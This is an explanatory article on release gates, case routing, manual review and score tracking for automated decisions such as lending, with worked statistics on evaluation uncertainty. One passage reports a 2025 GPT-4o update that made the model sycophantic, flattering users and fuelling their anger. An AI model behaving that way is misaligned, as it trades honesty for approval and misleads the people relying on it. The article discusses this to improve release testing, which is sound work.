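# Score gates, manual review and score tracking for high-impact automated decisions

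## What are score gates, manual review and score tracking?

Score gates, manual review and score tracking are checks on computer models that make or help make decisions about people. Such a model is a program that has learned from past records to predict something about a new case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. A score gate is an automatic test with a pass mark. In manual review, a person examines a result and can change it. The reviewer needs the relevant information, enough time and the authority to overrule the model. Score tracking means recording a model's measured performance at intervals, so staff notice a decline and can show an auditor what happened.

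Organisations often combine score gates, manual review and score tracking because errors in high-impact decisions can be costly. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, describe how Michigan's unemployment agency, relying on an AI-driven system, falsely accused thousands of benefit recipients of fraud. Some lost their benefits and reported fines as high as $100,000.

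### High-impact decisions

A high-impact decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Common examples are decisions on credit, work, benefits, housing and health care. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies are run, gave a more exact definition in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. A use of AI is high-impact under this definition when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain listed interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to credit, employment, housing, insurance and education. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including deciding on federal loans, screening job applicants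 and diagnosing patients. An agency that disagrees must put its reasons in writing.

M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test and monitor their high-impact uses of AI. It does not bind private lenders, though its definition of high-impact use also fits their decisions.

OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, bases the test on what actually justifies a decision. If an official reads the applicant's own documents, weighs them against the job's requirements and would reach the same result without the AI summary, the AI output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice just ratify the output, it is a principal basis, even if the written procedure says otherwise.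 A score that nobody can trace back to the candidate's answers is also a principal basis, even if an official certifies it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that an AI tool may summarise and recommend candidates, heavily influencing who gets the job, and still escape the safeguards. Federal records give this worry some basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory, 12.3% of the total. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 lists, 32 had lost their earlier risk label, and in more than half of those cases the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. OPM's test is sensible, but it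 depends on officials actually reading the files, and an agency that declares a use not high-impact also drops the mandatory monitoring that would help to show whether they do.

British law gives human involvement a larger role. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains in its consultation draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the special rules on automated decisions apply only where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and no human was meaningfully involved. A decision therefore falls outside those rules if a reviewer was meaningfully involved. The difference between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because token review is not enough in either.

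Martin and colleagues object to any yes-or-no label, arguing that scrutiny should rise with a system's autonomy. AI in benefits work ranges from software that turns scanned forms into text to systems that decide claims without human involvement. Their objection was to an earlier draft policy, but it still applies because M-25-21 kept the yes-or-no structure.

### Two things called gating

People use the word "gating" for two different operations, which causes much confusion. A release gate is a check on whether an organisation may use a particular model version at all, and it is run when the organisation wants to change models. Case routing happens throughout the day and determines whether the organisation may act on the model's output in one person's case or a human reviewer should decide.

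Google's machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow contains a release gate, which tests new models separately from any decision on an applicant's case. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains that the software runs a new model and the one currently in service on the same evaluation data and compares their results. If the new model meets criteria that the developers chose beforehand, the software marks it as "blessed", and the next component may put it into production.

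The American mortgage market has a long-running example of case routing. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures home loans. Nearly all new applications for that insurance pass through a scoring algorithm that HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* describes. The algorithm returns either "Accept", which means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with certain exceptions, or "Refer", which means that a human underwriter must assess it. Lenders may not approve or deny a loan on the score alone.

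Other systems use two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes automatically accepting cases above a high probability and rejecting those below a low one, and sending the uncertain cases in between to people.

Manual review has a place in both release gates and case routing, but the reviewer does a different job in each. At a release gate, people read the test results and a sample of the errors, then decide whether to sign off the version. In case routing, a reviewer opens one applicant's file. Signing off a version is not a review of anyone's application. Similarly, ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that helping to design a model that scores job candidates does not by itself give managers and psychologists meaningful involvement in the decision on a candidate. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision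 making guidance*, a law firm's summary, gives the regulator's reason, which is that design work happens before any real decision and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome. The ICO also wants human involvement to reach every candidate, which does not happen if an employer's software rejects the bottom half and staff read only the rest.

Sending a case to a person does not eliminate errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) counts the loss that remains after review, including loss from the reviewer's mistakes, when it compares routing rules. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, also treats human review as part of the system being tested.

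Score tracking begins once a version is in use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding advice to large banks, distinguishes validation, generally done before first use, from monitoring, done afterwards as products, clients and market conditions change. Part of this work is comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly have staff check a random sample of AI outputs, an arrangement known as "human alongside the loop".

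### One lender, two versions

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 loan applications a year. It uses version A of a model, and its developers propose replacing it with version B. Each version gives every applicant a score, which is their estimated probability of repaying. The lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and refuses the rest.

To compare the versions, the developers run both on a test set of past cases that neither version learned from and whose outcomes the lender knows. This one holds 1,000 loans from the years before the lender used a model. Of those borrowers, 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. The set leaves out people the lender turned away in those years, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Version A gets 90.0% of the cases right and version B gets 91.5%. A lender that approved everybody would get 80% right.

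These figures reflect two kinds of error, false approvals (loans to people who then default) and false refusals (rejections of people who would have repaid).

| Result on 1,000 test cases | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 740 | 730 |
| Would repay, refused (false refusal) | 60 | 70 |
| Would default, refused | 160 | 185 |
| Would default, approved (false approval) | 40 | 15 |
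| Accuracy | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Precision | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 92.5% | 91.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 740 out of 780 for version A. Recall is the share of good applicants who get a loan, which is 740 out of 800 for version A. Version B has better precision but worse recall, so its whole advantage in accuracy comes from avoiding bad loans. Some of the 1.5-point gap could also be due to chance, because 1,000 cases is not many.

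If next year's applicants resemble the test set, switching to version B would cut false approvals from 4,000 a year to 1,500 and raise false refusals from 6,000 to 7,000. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. Approving someone with repayment probability *p* is then profitable only if *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 80%, so the lender sets its threshold there. If a lost good loan counts as one unit and a default as four, version A's errors on the test set cost the lender 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 units and version B's cost 70 + 4 × 15 = 130. The lender will therefore prefer version B. The extra 1,000 creditworthy people it would refuse each year might not, and this calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to them.

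### Equal accuracy, different harm

Two models with the same accuracy can hurt different people. Suppose the lender keeps version A but lowers the threshold from 80% to 30%. In the test set, this approves another 80 applicants, of whom 40 repaid and 40 defaulted. False refusals fall from 60 to 20, false approvals rise from 40 to 80, and accuracy stays at 90.0%. Some of the harm shifts from people who were wrongly refused a loan to the lender and to people who got a loan they could not repay.

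Two models can also match on every figure in the table but distribute the harm differently between groups. Suppose 200 of the 800 good applicants are self-employed. One model wrongly refuses 15 of them and 45 of the other 600, which is 7.5% of each group. A second model wrongly refuses 45 of the self-employed and 15 of the others, or 22.5% against 2.5%. Both models make 60 false refusals, and if they also make the same number of false approvals, their accuracy, precision and recall are identical. But the second model is nine times as likely to refuse a creditworthy self-employed applicant as other creditworthy applicants. The difference appears only when results are broken down by group, which TensorFlow's gate can do if developers specify the groups.

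### Calibration

None of these measures shows calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each applicant in a group a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% of the group will repay.

A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. If version A gives 30,000 applicants a year an average repayment probability of 99% and only 96% of them repay, the lender expects 300 defaults and gets 1,200. Lowering the average score to 96% need not change accuracy, because 96% also clears the 80% threshold.

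Such an error does the most harm in case routing, because the lender uses the stated probability to decide who needs no human review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore bases its routing rule on a calibrated score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* works out the trade-off between accuracy and reviewers' workload for a real record-matching system, but assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated. If they are not, the expected saving in review time may come with more errors than planned.

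### What each check can catch

A release gate can stop a bad version before it affects anyone. If a programming error makes version B read monthly income as yearly income, its test score will probably fall sharply and the lender will not deploy it. Manual review and score tracking would reveal the same error only after the lender had refused people.

Manual review can catch errors specific to one case. For example, a credit file may mix up two people with the same name. One such file barely changes a score calculated over 1,000 cases, and nothing in the model's input shows the mistake, but a reviewer who reads the documents and phones the applicant can correct it.

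Score tracking is meant to detect slow change. Suppose unemployment rises, and of 10,000 approved borrowers given a 90% chance of repaying, 1,600 default instead of the expected 1,000. The release test still gives the same result because it uses old loans, and a reviewer sees a few disappointing cases but no pattern. The shortfall becomes visible only when someone compares predictions with repayments month after month.

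However, tracking also misses many errors. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's repayment records will contain none of the 7,000 false refusals that version B might produce in a year. The old test set gives a rough estimate of their number, but someone has to go back and read the refusals to find the people affected.

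## How does an automated gate decide whether a model version may be used?

An automated gate runs a candidate version on a set of test cases and checks its scores against rules the organisation wrote beforehand. The lender's developers first freeze version B, so that nobody can change it during the test, and run it on the 1,000 past loans. The gate applies its rules and sends the result to a named person, who approves or refuses the release. If that person approves, version B processes live applications alongside version A for a while without affecting any decision. It then decides a small share of live applications and, if nothing goes wrong, all of them. The lender keeps version A ready in case it has to switch back.

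Google published early versions of this practice: TensorFlow's release gate and the ML Test Score, a rubric for judging whether a machine-learning system is ready for use. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, notes that the rubric covers traditional machine learning but not systems that generate text. Several companies have since described gates that also cover text-generating systems.

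### Fixing the version

A version includes more than the model. The lender's version B also includes the code that prepares each applicant's data and the 80% approval threshold. A version of a language-model system also includes the prompt, which here means its standing instructions. Changing any of these parts can change decisions, as lowering version A's threshold did.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes tests of a language model that filters false alarms from secret scanning, the company's search for keys and other credentials programmers accidentally left in their code. The team recorded the versions of the prompt, model and test data, and the configuration of the whole system, for every run. It changed one major thing at a time so it could tell which change caused a result.

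A gate has to test the exact combination of changes that will go into use, because testing each change separately can miss problems they cause together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update contained several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

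The gate also needs a rule for cases that produce no score, for example because the software crashed. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian IT consultancy uses on clients' systems for answering questions from company documents. It can return promote, manual review, block or "not evaluable", and a single case without evidence stops automatic promotion. De Jesus (2026), in *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services*, published the code of a gate that came out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. That code averages the available scores and skips cases without one. If 30 of 150 answers had no score and 108 of the other 120 were right, it would report 90%, although the test had confirmed only 72% of all the answers as right.

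### Four kinds of rule

Suppose the lender's gate has four rules. An absolute floor requires recall of at least 90%, so the version must approve at least 90% of the applicants who would repay. A limit on decline lets recall fall at most one percentage point below that of the version in use. A group floor requires recall of at least 88% among the self-employed and, separately, among everyone else. The fourth rule makes reading a blank income field as an income of zero a hard failure, which blocks a version however good its averages are.

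Each rule can block a version that the other three would pass.

| Candidate | Absolute floor | Limit on decline | Group floors | Hard failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version B: recall 91.3%, down from 92.5%, similar in both groups | Pass | Block | Pass | Pass |
| Version C: recall 92.5%, but 77.5% among the self-employed | Pass | Pass | Block | Pass |
| Version D: recall 92.5% in both groups, one blank income read as zero | Pass | Pass | Pass | Block |
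| Version E: recall 89.9%, down from 90.8%, similar in both groups | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Version E is the third release in a row to approve seven fewer good applicants than the one before. Each release lowered recall by no more than one percentage point, but together the three lowered it from 92.5% to below the floor.

In De Jesus's simple example of a floor, the gate required 85% accuracy on 150 questions about company filings. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, scored 81.3%. The model fell six correct answers short, a gap that chance alone could produce. The score also depends on the gate's rule for correct answers, which allows any number within 5% of the true one, so $104 million passes when the figure in the filing is $100 million.

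A gate with minimum scores, or floors, on several measures catches more problems than a gate with a floor on only one. Maiorano's gate, for a marketing assistant still in development, had five floors, covering task completion, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and source citation. It rejected two early builds that completed every task but cited sources in only half of the cases that needed them. Without the floor on citation, both would have passed. Over the next 36 runs, task success fell as low as 91.5%, which did not trigger a rejection because the floor was 80%. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests, since the test set had grown from 59 cases to as many as 133. This is plausible, but checking it requires running an older build on the new tests. A gate that limits how far scores may fall between versions requires this comparison every time.

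Such a limit has to allow for chance, because version B's loss of recall comes from just 10 applicants. Zeloni and colleagues calculate the probability that the new version is worse by more than a set margin:

*ρ* = P(*p*_B < *p*_A − *δ*)

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the true success rates of the old and new versions, and *δ* is the smallest decline that matters, three percentage points by default. The gate blocks a version if *ρ* is at least 80% and sends it to manual review if *ρ* is at least 50% but below 80%. For the lender's recall figures, if *δ* is one point, *ρ* is about 57% and version B would go to a reviewer. If *δ* is three points, *ρ* is about 10% and version B would pass.

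The formula helps only modestly. Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates that were truly five points worse than the old version. A simple rule, which promoted anything scoring no more than three points below the old version, let through 29% to 42% of them, depending on the number of test cases. The new gate let through 22% to 35% when it required review at a probability of 40% or higher. At the default threshold of 50%, it was sometimes no better than the simple rule. Even with 200 test cases, the 40% threshold let through more than a fifth of the worse versions and held back about a quarter of the unchanged ones.

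A detailed example of group floors comes from outside lending. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, approves new software. In its collision tests, Waymo sets separate minimum scores for different groups of traffic scenarios, so good results around other cars do not hide bad results around cyclists.

Hard failures suit errors that are unacceptable even once. Zeloni and colleagues' gate has a fixed list of such errors, including leaked personal data and forbidden phrases, and any one of them blocks the version even if someone has mistakenly set that check to report only. De Jesus's gate fails a system that drafts client letters if a single draft contains a prohibited phrase such as "guaranteed returns". The check searches only for listed phrases, so a draft that made the same promise in other words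 could get through. Maiorano's gate uses an average even for safety. A build needs to pass 95% of the safety tests, but the gate rejects it outright only below 66.5%. A build that failed three safety tests in ten would go to the engineers to resolve, which is too lenient for decisions on loans or medical care.

### Thresholds and the cost of errors

Organisations often base thresholds on a system's existing performance. Maiorano set the minimum for completed tasks 12 to 15 points below the assistant's usual result. A minimum set this way detects a sharp drop in performance, but it doesn't account for the harm an error causes.

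If GitHub's model wrongly suppresses an alert, a real key stays exposed, whereas a false alarm only wastes some of a developer's time. The team therefore treated recall, here the share of real secrets that the system still flags, as a safety constraint. A change could go forward only if any loss of recall stayed within a range fixed in advance. The team chose the option that removed the most false alarms among those that met this condition and were fast, cheap and reliable enough. This option cut false alarms by 95% on the test data. GitHub did not publish the permitted loss of recall, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the constraint gave.

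On the test set, version B makes 25 fewer false approvals than version A, which saves 100 units at four units each, but 10 more false refusals. Version B is therefore better as long as each false refusal causes a total loss of less than 10 units to the lender and the applicant. The lender loses only one unit when it turns away a good borrower, so if its limit blocks version B, it is in effect putting the harm to each such applicant at more than nine units. That may be reasonable for a mortgage that a family needs to buy a home, but less so for a small loan that another lender would grant the next day. A full calculation would also count the harm that a default does to the borrower, which favours version B. The lender should settle these values before the test so that its developers can't argue for whatever limit their candidate meets.

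The developers might get version B through the gate by lowering its approval threshold slightly. If this approved two more good borrowers in the test set, recall would be 91.5%, which is within the limit. However, the changed model would be a new version and would have to go through the whole gate again, and repeated attempts on the same loans make it more likely that a version passes by chance.

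Sometimes no threshold separates good outputs from bad ones well enough. In *Scalable Oversight*, Retolaza Ardanaz (2026) built a gate for AI summaries of customer calls at KPN, a Dutch telecoms company, aiming to catch at least 80% of bad summaries while failing at most 25% of good ones. Retolaza Ardanaz tested two automatic measures of factual accuracy on 32 summaries that human review had clearly passed or failed, and neither met both targets. The better one caught 80% of the bad summaries but failed 58% of the good ones. The finished gate passed a few summaries automatically, failed none and left most for people to review. That is more work than KPN would have wanted, but it is the right result when the scores cannot separate good summaries from bad ones.

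### Checking a model judge against people

The lender knows which borrowers in its test set repaid, so it can count version B's errors directly. It would have no such answer key for a language model that summarises bank statements or writes refusal letters. Organisations often grade text like this with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge can make mistakes, so people need to grade a sample first and compare their grades with the judge's.

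Zeloni and colleagues require at least 30 human-labelled cases for a rough check and 100 or more before a judge's scores may block a release. The sample must include borderline cases, and at least 30% of it must be good outputs and at least 30% bad. Two people label it independently, and their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. Until the judge passes, its scores can only be used to send cases to review. The check applies only to the judge model, grading instructions and threshold that were tested, so a new judge model must be checked again.

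Percentage agreement can mislead. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90% of refusal letters. They would agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement is a poor result. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

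Measured agreement between automated scores and reference labels varies widely. In Retolaza Ardanaz's study, which used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judge models, the best single score built into the testing platform reached a kappa of 0.29 with the human labels, and the best pair of scores reached 0.41. On a public set of conversations, one of the same scores reached a perfect 1.0. But the reference labels there came from other automatic measures, so that result does not show agreement with people.

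Zeloni and colleagues tested two older judges on 1,200 answers from a public benchmark, asking whether the source documents supported each answer. They measured the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer above an unsupported one, where guessing would give 0.5. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, got 0.60, but its output gave no hint of a problem because every response was in the right format and came with a plausible explanation. GPT-4o got 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on the easiest of the 12 datasets. The reference labels came from language models that the benchmark's makers had calibrated against human labels, so these scores are also not direct measures of agreement with people. Newer judges may do better, but the variation between subjects is a good reason for an organisation to test a judge on its own cases.

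A judge and a gate can disagree because they detect different faults, so low agreement does not always mean that the judge is bad. Maiorano compared a judge's verdicts with the gate's on 60 cases and found a kappa of 0.13. The gate counted slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which a judge cannot detect from the text. The judge found faults in content that the gate had missed.

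GitHub treats a judge's verdict as one more prediction and uses it mainly to decide which cases people should review. Clear, low-risk cases go through automatically. People review the uncertain, disputed and high-impact ones, and regularly sample cases on which the judge was confident. This is a sensible default for high-impact decisions until a judge has agreed well with human labels on the same kind of case.

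### Sign-off and exceptions

An approver needs to see more than the word "pass" to judge a version. De Jesus built a screen for risk officers that shows which versions passed, on which test set and when. They can then open the average, lowest and highest score on each measure, then the individual cases, and finally the steps the system took in each one. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* explains that every training run at the company produces a standard report on data quality, the most important inputs and the test results, and that the readiness review is based on this report. The lender's approver would need the counts of false approvals and false refusals for both versions, the results by group, the failed cases and a list of anything the test did not cover.

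The approver also needs the authority to refuse a version that passed. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, and it launched the update on the basis of the test results and user feedback. It later called that decision "the wrong call" and changed its process so that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good.

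Approvers should be independent of the developers, who want their work released and have usually chosen the tests. Bank guidance calls informed criticism from independent people "effective challenge". At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each test method propose targets and write up the results, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. Safety experts who did not develop or run the test methods document and question the process, and another reviewer checks their work for bias. All of these people work inside Waymo, and the company has not published its full set of targets. Waymo makes its decision by judgement across twelve criteria with no formal order of priority, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. In Maiorano's gate, by contrast, the engineering team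 reviews any build that narrowly misses a threshold.

An exception allows a version to be used even though it broke a rule. The person who grants it should be senior to the developers and accountable for the consequences. In US federal agencies, only the chief AI officer may waive a safeguard on a high-impact use, and must give written reasons and renew the waiver every year. For the lender, an exception for version B would name the broken rule (recall fell by 1.25 points against a limit of 1), the reason, the person responsible and an end date. Quietly raising the limit to 1.5 points would also let version B through, but with no record of the exception, so Zeloni and colleagues keep thresholds in a versioned file and report them with each run. Hard failures should have no exceptions, because the developers can fix the error and run the test again.

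### Shadow runs and staged release

In a shadow run, the new version receives the same live applications as the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. This tests the new version on current applications, which old test cases cannot do. In 2025, Uber ran shadow tests for more than 75% of its critical online uses and planned to cover the rest.

In the lender's test set, version A approved 78.0% of applicants and version B 74.5%. If version B approves only 50% of live applicants in its shadow run, something is probably wrong with the data it receives, and the lender can find the fault before version B wrongly refuses anyone a loan. Staff can also read a sample of the applications on which the versions disagree. When version A approves a borrower whom version B would have refused, the lender later sees whether that borrower repays, but it never learns whether an applicant whom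 version A refused would have repaid.

Next, the new version handles a small share of real decisions. Uber starts a new model on a small share of traffic and automatically returns to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor load cross a limit. Waymo releases new software in phases, city by city, and caps the number of miles the fleet may drive to limit the harm if the tests missed something.

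Lenders have a harder time knowing when to stop a rollout because a default may take a year or more to appear, while a slow system response shows up within minutes. In the first weeks, the lender can watch only indirect signs, such as the approval rate, the spread of scores and differences between groups. Even with much faster feedback, OpenAI took several days to withdraw a GPT-4o update. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw problems with the model's behavior by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

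A rollback restores the old model but does not reverse the new one's decisions. If version B decides 5% of the lender's applications for a month, it handles about 417 people and, at the test-set rate, wrongly refuses about 29 of them. After switching back, the lender still has to find the applications version B refused and decide them again.

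## Why is a single evaluation run weak evidence?

Version B's accuracy of 91.5% comes from one evaluation run on 1,000 past loans. The lender wants to know how often version B would be right on all applications of the same kind. The test score only estimates that figure, and a different sample of 1,000 loans would have produced a slightly different score. A gate that just compares the score with a threshold doesn't account for this uncertainty.

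Much of the current practice for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treated an evaluation as an experiment and its questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. This lets evaluators use standard statistical formulas from other sciences.

### Where the variation comes from

The choice of test cases affects every model's score. By chance, the lender's 1,000 loans may include a few more easy cases than another sample would.

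Random output mainly affects language models, which usually generate text with some randomness and so may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The lender's repayment model gives an application the same score every time. But if the lender also uses a language model to estimate applicants' monthly income from their bank statements, that model may produce different figures from the same statement on two runs.

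The wording of the prompt also matters. When De Jesus told Claude Sonnet to act as a finance expert, its accuracy on a ten-question sample rose from 90% to 100%. That is a difference of one question, which could be due to the new wording or to chance. De Jesus uses such samples for demonstrations and counts only full runs as evidence for reviewers.

Retraining with the same data and code usually produces a different model, because training usually involves random choices. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that over a small number of training steps this variation can exceed the real improvement. A gate tests one frozen version, so the variation does not add to the uncertainty of that version's score. The variation matters if the lender retrains every month and relies on last month's result.

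A model judge adds its own variation. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had a judge grade the same 100 answers twice, with and without the record of an automatic checking step. On the 90 questions that had an answer, the average grade was 1.544 out of 2 with the record and 1.500 without. Only five of the 100 grades differed, and all five were higher with the record.

Judges can also make errors that do not average out. Suppose 90% of the lender's refusal letters are good, and a judge passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It will pass 87.5% of all letters, so testing more letters brings the score closer to 87.5% rather than the true 90%.

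### How uncertain is one score?

If each case is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct cases and *n* is the number of independent cases. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. If the lender repeated the test on many fresh samples of loans, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

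For version A, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy is 90.0% give or take 1.9 points. Version B's accuracy is 91.5% give or take 1.7 points. Halving either interval would take four times as many loans. The calculation assumes that the test loans resemble future applications, which a larger sample does not guarantee.

Claude Sonnet scored 81.3% at De Jesus's gate, which had a floor of 85% and used 150 questions from a public test called FinanceBench. The gate's code doesn't calculate an interval, but the same formula gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 88%, so the true accuracy could be on either side of the floor. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would fail this gate about half the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would pass about 6% of the time. The run therefore did not show that the system fell short of the floor.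 Holding the release back was still reasonable, because nobody had shown that the system met it.

The usual standard error formula becomes unreliable with few cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every case right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

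Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy instead of from the score. For ten correct answers out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. For the FinanceBench result, it runs from 74% to 87%, which leads to the same conclusion as before.

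Small samples are common even in large tests, because each group floor applies to only part of the data. If a version approves 185 of the lender's 200 self-employed borrowers who repaid, its recall for the group is 92.5%, with a Wilson interval from 88% to 95%. The lower end is at the lender's 88% floor. With 37 approvals out of 40, recall would still be 92.5%, but the interval would run from 80% to 97%.

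If a version makes no hard failures in 1,000 cases, its true hard-failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 a year among the lender's 100,000 applications.

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose 1,000 bank statements come from 100 customers with ten statements each. A model that misreads one bank's layout may get all ten of a customer's statements wrong, so the test contains less information than 1,000 unrelated statements. If cases come in groups of *m* and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten statements per customer and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as the simple formula gives. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard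 error was three times the simple one.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Running a language model several times on the same cases averages out its random output. It does nothing about the choice of cases. For *n* cases and *k* runs per case, the variance of the average score is

Var = (*σ*_b² + *σ*_w² / *k*) / *n*

Here *σ*_b², the variance between cases, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one case to another. The average variance within cases, *σ*_w², measures how much the results differ when the model repeats the same case. A case's variance is 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time, and zero if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. Running each case more times shrinks only the second term, while adding cases shrinks both.

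Suppose the lender's statement reader is right 90% of the time, with *σ*_b² = 0.07 and *σ*_w² = 0.02.

| Statements | Runs per statement | Total runs | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±4.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±3.8 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 |

Five runs on 200 statements use as many model calls as one run on 1,000 statements but give an interval twice as wide. A common mistake is to treat those five runs as 1,000 independent results and report ±1.9 points.

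*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variance for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Treating all runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. These figures come from one benchmark and a setting with fairly little randomness, so repeats may help more elsewhere.

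Repeats can still be worthwhile if new cases are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per case as

*k** = √((*σ*_w² / *σ*_b²) × (*c*_case / *c*_run))

where *c*_case is the cost of adding a case and *c*_run is the cost of one model run. If a person has to check each new bank statement and this costs 100 times as much as a model run, the lender should use about five runs per statement. It needs at least two runs per statement to measure the within-case variance at all, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three.

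Developers sometimes try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this, using the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the between-case variance is 1/12 and the within-case variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the within-case variance disappears but the between-case variance rises to 1/4. A single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and repeating it no longer reduces that uncertainty.

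Setting the temperature to zero may not make runs identical. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found about as much spread between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7. It suggests possible causes, such as how providers batch requests, but did not test them. In its experiments, clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised average scores without reducing the spread.

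### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Versions A and B were tested on the same loans, so the lender can compare them loan by loan. Both were right on 875 loans and wrong on 60. Only version B was right on another 40, and only version A was right on the other 25. The lender can judge which version is better only from these 65 disagreements.

If *b* is the number of cases that only version B got right and *a* the number that only version A got right, the gain and its standard error are

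*d* = (*b* − *a*) / *n*

SE(*d*) = √(((*b* + *a*) / *n* − *d*²) / *n*)

For the lender, the gain is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 3.1 points. Version B is probably more accurate, but the test does not quite rule out that the versions are equally accurate. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time.

Without pairing, the interval would run from −1.0 to 4.0 points, because the calculation would treat the two scores as if they came from different samples of loans. Pairing removes much of the uncertainty about whether the sample was easy or hard, since both versions were tested on the same loans. Zeloni and colleagues deliberately treat the two runs as independent in their gate. This overstates the uncertainty and sends more versions to manual review, which they accept because an unnecessary review does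 less harm than releasing a worse version.

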